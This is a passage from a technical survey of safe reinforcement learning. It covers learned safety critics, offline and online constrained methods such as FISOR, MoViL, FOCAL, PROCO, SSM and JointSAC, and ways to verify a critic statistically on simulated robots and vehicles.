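| V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Q_h(s, a) > 0 | 0 |
| V_h(s) > 0 | any | exp(−α₂ A_h(s, a)) |

The policy imitates the most rewarding feasible actions in feasible states and the least harmful actions in infeasible states, as in the two-part objective of Yu and colleagues. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour.

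The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action in several steps. In training, the algorithm takes a recorded action a, mixes it with noise z to get a_t = c_t a + σ_t z, and asks a network z_θ to predict the noise. The loss is

w(s, a) · |z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)|².

Without the weight, the model would reproduce the recorded actions in their original proportions. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if training is perfect, the weight scales these proportions by exactly w. At deployment the agent generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

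### Three separate learning problems

An offline Lagrangian method has to maximize reward, limit cost and stay close to the data simultaneously. Its reward and cost critics evaluate the current policy, the policy depends on both critics and the Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier depends on the cost critic, so an error in any of them spreads to the others.

FISOR separates these tasks. The safety critic estimates V_h*, which does not depend on the current policy. The reward critic learns from recorded actions, also without using the policy. Only the last task, weighted imitation, involves the policy, so the three tasks can run one after another and the policy's errors cannot affect the critics.

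This separation can reduce reward, because the reward critic also learns from infeasible actions. In the earlier two-route example, the reward critic gives route L a value of 10 if the data include the unsafe exit. FISOR's policy then favours L, but at the fork it may imitate only the safe exit and earn 1 instead of the 5 available on route R. Leaving infeasible actions out of the reward critic's training would fix this, but would make the reward critic depend on the safety critic.

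### Results on the shared benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for safe offline learning. Nine tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (another robot simulator), and nine from MetaDrive (a driving simulator). The cost score is the average cost per episode divided by a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others, and a policy counts as safe if its score is at most 1. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the worst return in the dataset and 1 is the best.

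In a 2024 comparison of seven methods, only FISOR was safe on all 26 tasks, and it had the highest reward among safe methods on most of them. A Lagrangian method's average cost was between 7 and 12 times the limit in the three groups of tasks.

Although FISOR aims for zero violations, the benchmark tests only average cost. FISOR's score of 0.89 on a task where a car pushes a box means a cost of about nine per episode. On a swimming task, FISOR had no violations, but its reward was −0.04, slightly below that of the worst recorded episode.

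Removing parts of the method showed that several were necessary. Replacing V_h with a cost critic lowered the reward on a car-running task from 0.73 to −0.33 and raised the cost on a drone task from 0.55 to 5.12. When the policy ignored infeasible states, the cost on a navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46 because the agent had not learned to recover from them.

### Learning sets instead of discounted values

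Discounting either shifts the zero threshold or shrinks the safety margin until small network errors can change the sign. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by learning sets. Their method, MoViL, starts from the constraint set K_0 and repeatedly removes states:

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads to a state in K_k.

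K_k contains the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint for k more steps. Under standard continuity conditions, the states that are never removed form exactly the largest feasible set.

To learn K_k, the algorithm labels a recorded transition 1 if it violates no constraint and ends in the learned K_{k−1}, and 0 otherwise. A classifier estimates the share of actions recorded in each state that are labeled 1, and the state stays in the set if this share is at least 10%. The labels are 0 or 1 at every stage, so they do not shrink as the horizon grows.

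The algorithm cannot restore a state it wrongly removes, and the error can cause it to remove the states before that one too. It therefore keeps every recorded state that was followed by at least k steps without a violation. Wang and Zhang prove that, for deterministic transitions and sufficiently accurate estimates, the algorithm produces no false-safe states in the limit and keeps any region where enough recorded actions lead back into it.

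MoViL is a safety filter learned offline. At deployment, a simple policy that imitates the best low-cost trajectories proposes an action. If a second classifier rejects it, the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten similar actions.

Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with a grid solution for a car that steers around a circular obstacle at constant speed. MoViL's set overlapped the true one by 99.3% and FISOR's by 94.5%. FISOR accepted no infeasible states but rejected 5.5% of the feasible ones, while MoViL accepted 0.4% of the infeasible states and rejected 0.6% of the feasible ones. Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's error to the shifted threshold. But discounting can only lower the value and enlarge the accepted set, and FISOR's set was too small, so the cautious regression is a more likely cause.

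### Following the critic's gradient

Keswani and colleagues address a problem with the exponential weights. If the weight is exp(A/T) and the critic overestimates the advantage A by 2T, the action counts 7.4 times as much as it should, so a few errors can dominate training. Practical versions cap the weights, but then every action at the cap counts equally.

Their method, FOCAL, uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs it from these numbers and the state. Training moves the reconstruction â towards lower values of

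- |a − â|² − λ_r Q_r(s, â), if both V_h(s) and Q_h(s, a) are at most zero,
- |a − â|² + λ_h Q_h(s, â), if both are positive.

The squared distance keeps the action close to the data, and the critic's gradient moves it towards more reward or less harm. The algorithm skips transitions where V_h and Q_h have different signs. Keswani and colleagues show that the variance of this update grows in proportion to the variance of the critic's error, whereas with exponential weights it grows exponentially.

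FOCAL is also faster than FISOR because it generates an action in one pass instead of many denoising steps. For 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds and FISOR took about 18. At deployment, FOCAL draws the hidden numbers at random, reducing their spread as V_h approaches zero so that it takes more typical actions in dangerous states. Among the candidate actions with Q_h at most zero, it executes the one with the highest Q_r.

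### Data without violations

Supervisors often stop a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded states then satisfy the constraint, even though the robot would have crashed without the supervisor. If h is −1 in every recorded state, the constant function V_h = −1 solves the discounted safety Bellman equation, and the critic classifies every state as safe.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, generate the missing violations. Their method, PROCO, has four steps:

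1. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask for a stricter rule than the description.
2. The algorithm checks the program against up to 100 recorded unsafe transitions and the safe data. It requests a revision if the program misses a violation or marks too many or too few safe states as unsafe.
3. Several dynamics models, trained on the data, simulate short continuations from recorded states. The algorithm keeps those that contain a violation.
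4. The safety critic trains on both recorded and simulated transitions. For the simulated ones, it uses the most dangerous next state that any of the models predicts.

The stricter rule places the labelled violations fewer steps from the recorded states, which helps because the models' errors accumulate with every simulated step. Other offline methods, including FISOR, can use the resulting critic.

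### How much the three methods gain

The table gives each method's average reward and cost score next to the FISOR results from the same evaluation.

| Method | Tasks | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | New reward | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| MoViL | 9 MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| FOCAL | 9 Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
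| FOCAL | 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| FOCAL | 9 MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 17 Safety-Gymnasium, violations removed | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

MoViL has the clearest gain, but its baseline, FISOR, may be weak. Wang and Zhang use a cost limit of 10 on every task, so FISOR's normalized cost of 0.38 on the driving tasks means an average cost of 3.8 per episode, compared with about 1.3 in FISOR's original evaluation. Their tests also suggest that MoViL's high reward comes mainly from imitating good trajectories. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the imitating policy alone earned the most reward, at a cost near the limit, and adding the viability check lowered the cost.

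FOCAL earns more reward than FISOR in two groups of tasks. On the driving tasks, it earns no more reward and its cost is almost three times FISOR's, though still within the limit.

PROCO makes the largest difference to safety. Without violations in the data, FISOR was unsafe on all 17 tasks. With PROCO it was safe on 15, but it lost most of its reward. Some of that reward came from unsafe behaviour, but Xue and colleagues found that PROCO still lowered reward when they restored all the recorded violations. Policies were less safe when PROCO used DeepSeek R1 as its language model than when it used o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

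### When the feasible actions fall into separate pieces

Suppose a car is heading for a pillar, its steering command runs from −1 to 1, and it must steer at least 0.5 to the left or right to get past. The feasible action set then has two pieces, from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, with unsafe actions between them.

Many reinforcement learning policies draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If half of the recorded drivers steered at −0.75 and half at 0.75, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.75. About half of its actions fall in the unsafe middle, and the most likely action sends the car straight into the pillar. A diffusion model can represent both peaks in the data.

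A single peak is less of a problem if the policy learns from critics instead of imitating mixed data, because the policy can settle on one side. With a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, fewer than 1% of its actions are unsafe. But it may settle on the side it discovers first, even if the other side offers more reward.

The offline results are mixed on whether a more expressive policy is needed. When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion model with a normal distribution on six tasks, the cost rose on all of them and exceeded the limit on five. But MoViL, which uses a normal distribution, stayed within its limit on all 17 tasks. It imitates only selected trajectories and checks each action before executing it, which may make a more expressive policy unnecessary.

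### Safe Score Matching

An online agent has no fixed set of good actions to imitate, so it needs another way to train a diffusion policy. *Safe Score Matching* (September 2026) derives one from the two critics. In a feasible state, it looks for the distribution over feasible actions that maximises the average of α_r Q_r(s, a) plus the entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this term keeps several good options in use. In an infeasible state, −βQ_h replaces α_r Q_r and all actions are allowed. The solution is the gated target distribution

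- π*(a | s) = exp(α_r Q_r(s, a)) / Z(s) for feasible actions in a feasible state, and zero for the others,
- π*(a | s) = exp(−βQ_h*(s, a)) / Z'(s) in an infeasible state,

where Z and Z' make the probabilities add up to one. The proof for a feasible state is short. For feasible actions, α_r Q_r equals log π* + log Z. For any candidate distribution, the objective is therefore log Z minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the candidate and π*. This divergence is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best choice.

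Computing Z would require an integral over all feasible actions. The score, which is the gradient of log π* with respect to the action, avoids this because Z does not depend on the action:

- α_r ∇_a Q_r(s, a) for a feasible action in a feasible state,
- −β ∇_a Q_h*(s, a) in an infeasible state.

The score gives the direction in which an action should move. The algorithm, SSM, trains the diffusion network to supply this direction:

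1. Generate an action from noise in five denoising steps, execute it and store the transition.
2. Estimate V_h for the next state as the lowest Q_h among eight candidates, namely one action from the policy and seven random variations of it.
3. Update the safety critic with the discounted target and the reward critic in the usual way.
4. Add noise to a stored action, use the signs of V_h and Q_h to select the reward or the safety gradient, and train the network towards it.

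If the state is feasible but the noisy action is not, the target probability is zero and the score is undefined. In that case, the implementation for the control tasks moves the action towards lower Q_h. The reward gradient can push a feasible action up to the boundary, while the safety gradient pushes an infeasible one back towards it. With only a few denoising steps and no final filter, an action can end up slightly outside the feasible region. The network also learns the score of finished actions rather than noisy ones, so its samples follow π* only approximately.

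### Quadrotors, an F16 and speed limits

The first three tests were simulated control tasks. A planar quadrotor had to follow a circle within a narrow height band, a three-dimensional quadrotor had to reach a target without touching the ground, and an F16 aircraft with 16 state variables had to hold a low altitude. SSM had the lowest tracking error on the planar task, ended closest to the target on the three-dimensional one, and stabilised the F16 most often.

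The researchers also measured each method's false-safe rate, which they defined as the share of starting states classified as safe from which the method's own policy violated the constraint. SSM had the lowest rate on the three-dimensional quadrotor and the F16. On the planar quadrotor, where the circular path repeatedly approaches the height limits, RESPO had a lower rate than SSM and also classified more states as safe. A Lagrangian method with a limit on expected cost classified more unsafe states as safe than any other method on every task.

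The candidates used in step 2 strongly affected the results. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, increasing their number from eight to 32 reduced the share of 500 test episodes with a violation from 2.2% to zero, but raised the final tracking error from 0.32 to 0.45. Replacing the candidates with FISOR's asymmetric regression raised the error to 3.6. The regression suits a fixed dataset, but an online agent can use its critic to evaluate new actions and correct the resulting mistakes.

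Two Safety-Gymnasium tasks penalise running or swimming too fast. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step episode, and the Lagrangian methods were trained with a budget of 25 such steps. SSM used a modified training target on these tasks.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
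| RESPO, ten times as many steps | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Lagrangian, normal distribution | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| Lagrangian, diffusion | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |

SSM had the lowest cost on both tasks. Yu and colleagues' method had a very high cost on HalfCheetah because, in two of the five runs, the learned multiplier fell to about zero and the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step. SSM has no multiplier, so it cannot fail this way.

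A further test on a navigation task compared the two kinds of policy with the limit on expected cost set to zero. The Gaussian policy earned a reward of 29.0 at a cost of 5.7, and the diffusion policy earned 36.3 at a cost of 1.3. SSM, which uses the reachability constraint, earned 36.1 at a cost of 1.0. On this task, most of the improvement over the Gaussian policy came from the diffusion policy, and the reachability constraint added little.

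## Putting reward and safety into one value function, 2023 to 2026

Almost every method so far learns reward and safety in separate critics and combines them with a switch, a multiplier or a gate. A few researchers have instead built the constraint into the function that ranks actions, so the agent takes the action with the best value. This is difficult because a single recursion has to add up rewards and task costs over time while also recording the worst moment for safety.

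### A cost budget as part of the state

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task by a cost l(s), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The agent must minimise the total cost without ever violating the constraint. The epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation, turns the total cost into a second constraint with a budget z:

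1. The lowest safe cost from s is the smallest z for which some policy has Σ l(s_t) ≤ z and also h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step.
2. Both conditions hold exactly when max{ max over t of h(s_t), Σ l(s_t) − z } is at most zero.
3. Some policy achieves this exactly when the minimum of that expression over all policies, V(s, z), is at most zero.

After the first step the agent has spent l(s), so its remaining budget is z − l(s). This gives the recursion

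V(s, z) = min over a of max{ h(s), V(s', z − l(s)) }.

The combined value function V(s, z) satisfies the safety Bellman equation with the budget z added as a state variable, and exceeding the budget also counts as a violation. The optimal value of the original constrained problem from state s is z*(s), the smallest z for which V(s, z) ≤ 0.

Suppose a robot goes from a start state to either a shortcut or a detour, after which the episode ends.

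| State | h | l |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 1 |
| Shortcut | +3 | 1 |
| Detour | −1 | 4 |

An episode that ends with z units left has the value −z. The shortcut therefore has the value max{3, 1 − z} and the detour max{−1, 4 − z}. The start uses up one unit, so

V(start, z) = max{ −2, min{ max{3, 2 − z}, max{−1, 5 − z} } }.

| Budget z at the start | Value via shortcut | Value via detour | V(start, z) |
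|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The smallest sufficient budget, z*, is 5, the cost of the safe route. With a budget below 2, the robot chooses the shortcut, because the safe route would exceed the budget by more than the shortcut violates the constraint. That choice depends on the units of h and l, but z* does not, since multiplying h by ten leaves every sign in the last column unchanged. If the shortcut were the only route, no budget would be sufficient.

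So and Fan train a policy and a value network that both take the budget z as an input, using random states and budgets. They then find z* for many states by bisection and train another network to predict it. Changing the budget only shifts the cost and leaves the gradients at the same scale, whereas a Lagrange multiplier scales the gradient of the safety term and can destabilise training as it grows. The budget also has the same units as the cost, which makes an upper limit easier to guess.

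Their hardest test in 2023 was a simulated F16 with 17 state variables. The aircraft had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground, inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high.

| Method | Safe flights | Flights that settled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 91.7% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| Lagrangian, zero cost allowed | 82.7% | 1.2% |
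| Epigraph form, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph form, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph form, predicted z* | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The epigraph method was about as safe as the Lagrangian method, and its flights settled 70 times as often. Some of the random starting states may have been infeasible, so the highest achievable safety rate is unknown. A fixed budget of zero did almost as well as the predicted one, so searching for z* raised the safety rate by only about three percentage points here.

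The method needs a simulator and doesn't account for the simulator's errors. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the related problem of reaching a goal safely at the lowest cost.

### Combining goals and constraints

So and Fan required the aircraft to settle at its goal because an agent that only has to reach a target may fly straight through it. Let g(s) be at most zero in the goal and positive elsewhere. The standard reach-avoid value is at most zero exactly when some policy reaches the goal without a violation on the way:

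V_RA(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V_RA(s') } }.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a discounted version of the reach-avoid value function that an agent can learn from samples. Neither the original nor the discounted value depends on what happens after the agent reaches its target.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, require safety after arrival as well. They minimise the larger of the lowest g and the highest h along the whole trajectory, and they prove that this problem breaks into two known ones. Suppose the agent reaches the goal at time t. From then on it can follow the safest policy, so the worst h still to come is V_h*(s_t). The agent therefore has to solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a stricter goal function,

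g̃(s) = max{ g(s), V_h*(s) }.

For example, the car on the wet road has to cross a line ten metres before the wall. The crossing counts only if the car is going 10 m/s or less, because V_h* is then at most zero at the line. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so V_h* is +30.

The larger of the separate values for reaching the goal and staying safe is not always the value for doing both. At a junction, the left road may lead to the goal and then to a crash, while the right road is safe but never reaches the goal. Both separate values are at most zero because each objective can be met alone, yet no policy can meet both. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, state this as a general inequality and prove which longer combinations can be broken into simpler values.

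| Task | Simpler problems | What the policy must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal safely | One reach-avoid value | Nothing |
| Reach a goal and stay there | Find where staying is possible, then reach that set | Nothing |
| Reach a goal and stay safe for ever | V_h*, then a reach-avoid value | Whether it has reached the goal |
| Reach N goals in any order | 2^N − 1 reach-avoid values | Which goals remain |
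| Visit N goals again and again | A loop of N linked values | Which goal comes next |

With two goals, the agent has to reach one of them at a place from which it can still reach the other. The same reasoning covers more goals, but ten goals require 1,023 values. For repeated visits, the value is defined in terms of itself, and the usual discounting does not guarantee a contraction. Sharpless, So and colleagues derived a new discounted equation with a single solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. They tested their learning algorithm on real drones and a four-legged robot, in herding and delivery tasks.

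The last column of the table concerns extra state. A robot midway between two goals must turn left or right depending on which one it has already visited, and its position does not contain that information. Adding two numbers to the state is enough for the two-objective problems. When the agent must reach a goal and stay safe, these are the lowest g and the highest h so far. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues prove that no further information about the past can improve the result.

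Even an exact value function can produce a useless policy. If the agent can reach the goal from every state and there is no discounting, waiting a step does not lower the value, so an agent that chooses arbitrarily among the best-valued actions may wait forever. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) construct policies that use the history of states to avoid this, and prove them optimal for several families of tasks. They also show that the Q function of such a task can serve as a safety filter for the whole task.

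An adversary complicates the combinations further. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a point on a line that starts at −2. The controller can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the adversary can push it either way at up to 1. The controller wins if the point enters the interval from −1 to 1 within four seconds, or if it is left of 1 at the end. The adversary can prevent the first outcome by pushing left or the second by pushing right. The controller still always wins, because the point cannot end up to the right of 1 without crossing the interval. Taking the better of the two separate values would therefore wrongly classify the task as impossible. Hirsch and colleagues solve such either-or tasks with a single equation whose final condition includes both outcomes. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends the two-objective results to games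 with an adversary.

### Capping the task value

Reaching a goal depends on the best moment of a trajectory. Many tasks instead have a reward at every step, such as the distance a robot walks. For these, Rao and colleagues proposed a joint value function in October 2026, which limits the reward still to come by the safety margin. In the sign convention used here, that margin is −Q_h^π(s, a), where π is the policy the agent is learning. With a scale factor K, the recursion is

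Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), −K h(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[ max over a' of Q(s', a') ], −K Q_h^π(s, a) }.

The full version also lets an adversary choose the worst disturbance after each action.

Where the margin is large, both minima equal their reward terms and the equation becomes ordinary Q-learning. Where an action leads to a violation, the margin is negative, and a large enough K makes Q negative too. Rewards are never negative in this formulation, so a safe course of action has a value of at least zero. The agent therefore avoids the violation by maximising Q. The low value also spreads back to earlier decisions, as it does for a reward critic trained behind a filter.

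The two functions in the recursion, Q and Q_h^π, depend on each other. The policy π takes the action with the highest Q. Q_h^π measures the safety of that policy and in turn limits Q. A solution is a pair of functions that satisfies both equations. With either function held fixed, the update of the other is a contraction. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make Q_h^π jump.

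Rao and colleagues handle this with two learning speeds. The safety critic learns quickly and keeps up with the policy, while the joint critic changes slowly. For finitely many states and actions, they prove two main results:

- **Safety.** If K is large enough and Q comes close enough to the set of functions whose best actions are all safe, learning drives Q into that set and keeps it there.
- **Reward.** If every policy in that set also keeps a margin of at least δ in every feasible state, and K is at least (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ), then Q converges to the highest reward any safe policy can earn. R_max is the largest reward per step.

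Neither result covers violations during training or shows that learning from an arbitrary start will reach the safe set. The safety result also assumes that the safety critic gives every infeasible action a clearly negative margin. Discounting can break this assumption, because it can make a distant but unavoidable failure look avoidable. Increasing K does not fix this, because it does not change the sign of the margin.

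### How much depends on the scale

The recursion compares reward with a scaled margin, so the choice of units can change the policy. In the earlier two-route example, route R safely gives a reward of 5, while the safe exit of route L gives 1. Suppose R passes half a metre from a wall and L stays three metres away. With h in metres, K = 1 and no discounting, R has the value min{5, 0.5} = 0.5 and L has the value min{1, 3} = 1, so the agent chooses L and receives 1. If h is in centimetres instead, the values are min{5, 50} = 5 and min{1, 300} = 1, so the agent chooses R and receives 5.

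Both routes are safe, so setting K too small lowers the agent's reward here without making the agent any safer as the constraint defines safety. The theorem avoids this by making K so large that the cap never applies to safe actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, K must be at least 1,010 for a margin δ of 0.1 and at least 10,100 for a margin of 0.01.

In a continuous problem, the largest feasible set usually includes states where V_h* is exactly zero. No policy has any margin there, so no finite K satisfies the condition. A finer grid has the same effect because it includes states closer to the boundary. For a finite K, Rao and colleagues also bound the loss by the reward a policy gives up to keep a margin of (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)K). That bound does not cover the boundary either, because it requires a policy with this margin in every feasible state.

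The same kind of threshold appears when a designer subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. *Safe Value Functions* proves that any large enough penalty makes the best controllers both safe and optimal under the constraint. In both cases the designer has to find the threshold, and a setting far above it makes the function harder for a neural network to learn.

Rao and colleagues used an exact calculation to show how large K may have to be. In their problem, a point on a line had to stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward was highest 1.2 units away. They solved the problem on a grid of 60,379 states without neural networks and compared each policy with the best safe one.

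| Method | Average loss of reward | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critics, best-rated feasible action | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Separate critics, switching filter | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, K = 5,000 | 1.108 | 3.563 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

No policy violated the constraint. The joint value function matched the best safe policy at K = 20,000, but at K = 10,000 it did worse than either pair of separate critics.

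The separate reward critics in this comparison learned without any constraint. Rao and colleagues also used two value functions to compute the best safe policy, but they allowed only feasible actions in the reward calculation. The losses of 0.301 and 0.452 therefore come from training the reward critic without the filter.

### Results on simulated robots

The neural-network version, JointSAC, was trained for five million steps on the 11 adversarial tasks used in the earlier comparison with a switching filter. Three tasks required a robot to stay upright, and the other eight had a speed limit. The table gives the average reward, with average cost in brackets, over 1,500 test episodes for four of the tasks.

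| Task | JointSAC | Switching filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, upright | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker, upright | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 (0) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on all 11 tasks, and it achieved the highest reward on six. On four others, a Lagrangian method had a higher reward but more violations. On the remaining task, balancing a pole, JointSAC scored 999 and two other methods scored 1,000.

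These results are strong, but the training departed from the theory. The joint critic's learning rate stayed at half the safety critic's, whereas the proof requires that ratio to go to zero. For each robot, Rao and colleagues chose the largest K that caused neither violations nor unstable training, which gave values between 200 and 1,200. Even with rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, K = 1,200 satisfies the condition for optimal reward only if the margin is at least 0.084 everywhere. When they varied K from 200 to 2,000 on four tasks, reward generally rose with K and safety changed little, but training on a walking task became unstable at high values.

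### Separate or joint

Separate critics are easier to reuse. V_h* depends on the machine and the constraint, so a warehouse robot with a new destination needs a new reward critic but can keep its safety critic. JointSAC also trains a safety critic, but that critic describes one policy for one task, so the agent has to learn both functions again if the reward changes. The epigraph form allows a new budget without retraining, but not a new cost function.

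A separate safety critic is also easier for an engineer to inspect, because its sign has one meaning. A joint value of 3 may mean that the agent will earn 3 with a large safety margin, or that it could earn 300 but has a scaled safety margin of 3. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) splits the value into one part that only checks feasibility and another that optimises return, on the grounds that finding a feasible policy is usually the easier problem.

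A joint value is more convenient once the task is fixed. No filter overrides the policy, so there are no abrupt corrections near the boundary. Training needs no multiplier, although K does part of the multiplier's job and the designer has to set K by hand. The agent also learns about safety first in the states that the task leads it to. In a cart-pole demonstration where the reward favoured moving right, the learned safe set grew towards the right-hand limit before it filled the rest of the space.

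The separation theorem implies that the joint design cannot achieve a higher maximum reward, so any advantage must come from faster or more reliable learning with imperfect critics. Rao and colleagues' robot experiments do not settle whether it has such an advantage, because they describe the task policy behind their switching filter as oblivious to safety. A fairer comparison would use a task policy trained behind the same learned filter, with the same number of steps and the same adversary.

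## Checking a learned safety critic, in simulation and on machines

The sign test and the separation theorem assume the exact safety value function, but a neural network only approximates it. In the proofs, the agent is in the feasible set at each step because its previous action was feasible, so even a small error breaks the guarantee if it causes one wrong judgement.

### Small errors at the boundary

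The car on the wet road needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so V_h* is 40 metres minus its distance to the wall. Suppose a critic's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of one metre. At 100 metres the true value is −60, so these errors are harmless. At 39 metres the true value is +1, and the critic has a 16% chance of classifying the car as safe. A stricter threshold lowers this chance but also rejects more states from which the car could still stop.

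| Threshold on the estimate | Accepts the doomed car at 39 m | Rejects the feasible car at 41 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| −1 m | 2.3% | 50% |
| −2 m | 0.1% | 84% |

On an open road, the strictest threshold only makes the car brake about two metres earlier, but in a corridor that leaves one metre of clearance, it would rule out the only route.

The theorem does not hold even when the critic's error has a known bound. Suppose every estimate of Q_h is within e of the true value. A filter with the threshold −e then never passes an infeasible action. But when it rejects a proposal, it executes the safe policy's action, which is the one with the lowest estimate. The true value of that action can be up to 2e above the lowest true value. If the state's true margin is smaller than 2e, the safe policy may therefore take the agent out of the feasible set. A test has to cover the critic and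 the safe policy together.

### Two error rates

The false-safe rate is usually the share of infeasible states that the critic classifies as feasible. The false-unsafe rate is the share of feasible states that it classifies as infeasible. Both require a true label for each state. When the state has only a few dimensions, a grid solution can provide the label. Otherwise, the tester starts a simulation from the state, runs the learned safe policy and records whether a violation follows.

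In simulation, "unsafe" labels are less reliable than "safe" ones. Without randomness, a run that stays safe proves that its starting state is feasible for at least the length of the run, but a run that ends in a violation shows only that this policy failed. A better policy might have stayed safe from the same state. The simulated false-safe rate therefore includes both the critic's errors and the policy's.

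The rates can also mislead when one kind of state is rare. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) simulated two cars that had to pass each other where a stranded vehicle narrowed the road. They chose 100,000 starts that were feasible by construction. Their policy failed from 286 of these, and the critic had classified all 286 as safe, so the false-safe rate was 100%, even though only 0.29% of all starts ended in failure. Another method classified every start as unsafe and so had a false-safe rate of zero, although it was useless for the task.

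### Comparison with a known solution

A grid solution can be used to check every part of the boundary, but only for systems with up to about six state variables. Some larger systems have a known solution because they separate into small independent problems. Feng and colleagues used one with 80 state variables, in which one uncontrolled unit influences 79 controllable ones. Their method had a false-safe rate of 2.1% and a false-unsafe rate close to zero. The adversarial training method of Hsu and colleagues had rates of 26% and 79% on the same problem. Such a test shows that a method can handle many dimensions, but a walking robot's dynamics don't separate this way, so its critic needs a different check.

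### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent starting states, runs the filtered agent from each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the failure rate were above 0.1%, the trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The tester can compute this bound without knowing the network or the dynamics, and it does not loosen as the number of state variables grows. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

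The bound applies only to the distribution of starts that the tester used. If 1% of the 3,000 starts were close to the boundary, the test contained 30 such runs, and the failure rate from such starts could still be as high as 9.5%. The bound also covers only the length of the runs and the disturbances that occurred in them. Changing the critic's threshold after seeing the results invalidates the bound, because the tester has then fitted the threshold to those runs.

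Two statistical methods set the threshold from data. Scenario optimisation chooses it from random runs and uses a bound that accounts for the choice. In conformal prediction, the tester computes the error in each run, for example in 999 runs, by subtracting the predicted value from the worst h that occurred, and then sorts the errors. The error in a new run from the same distribution is at most the 990th smallest of these with probability 99%. The threshold is the negative of that 990th error.

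At most 1% of all starting states will then pass the threshold and still lead to a violation. But if the critic accepts only 10% of starting states, up to 10% of the accepted states could lead to a violation. The tester should therefore sample from the accepted states.

Feng and colleagues report the verified volume, the share of the state space covered by a subset of the learned safe set. With confidence 1 − 10^−10, at most 1% of the states in that subset lead to a violation. For a single threshold fixed in advance, about 2,300 runs without a failure would be enough for that confidence.

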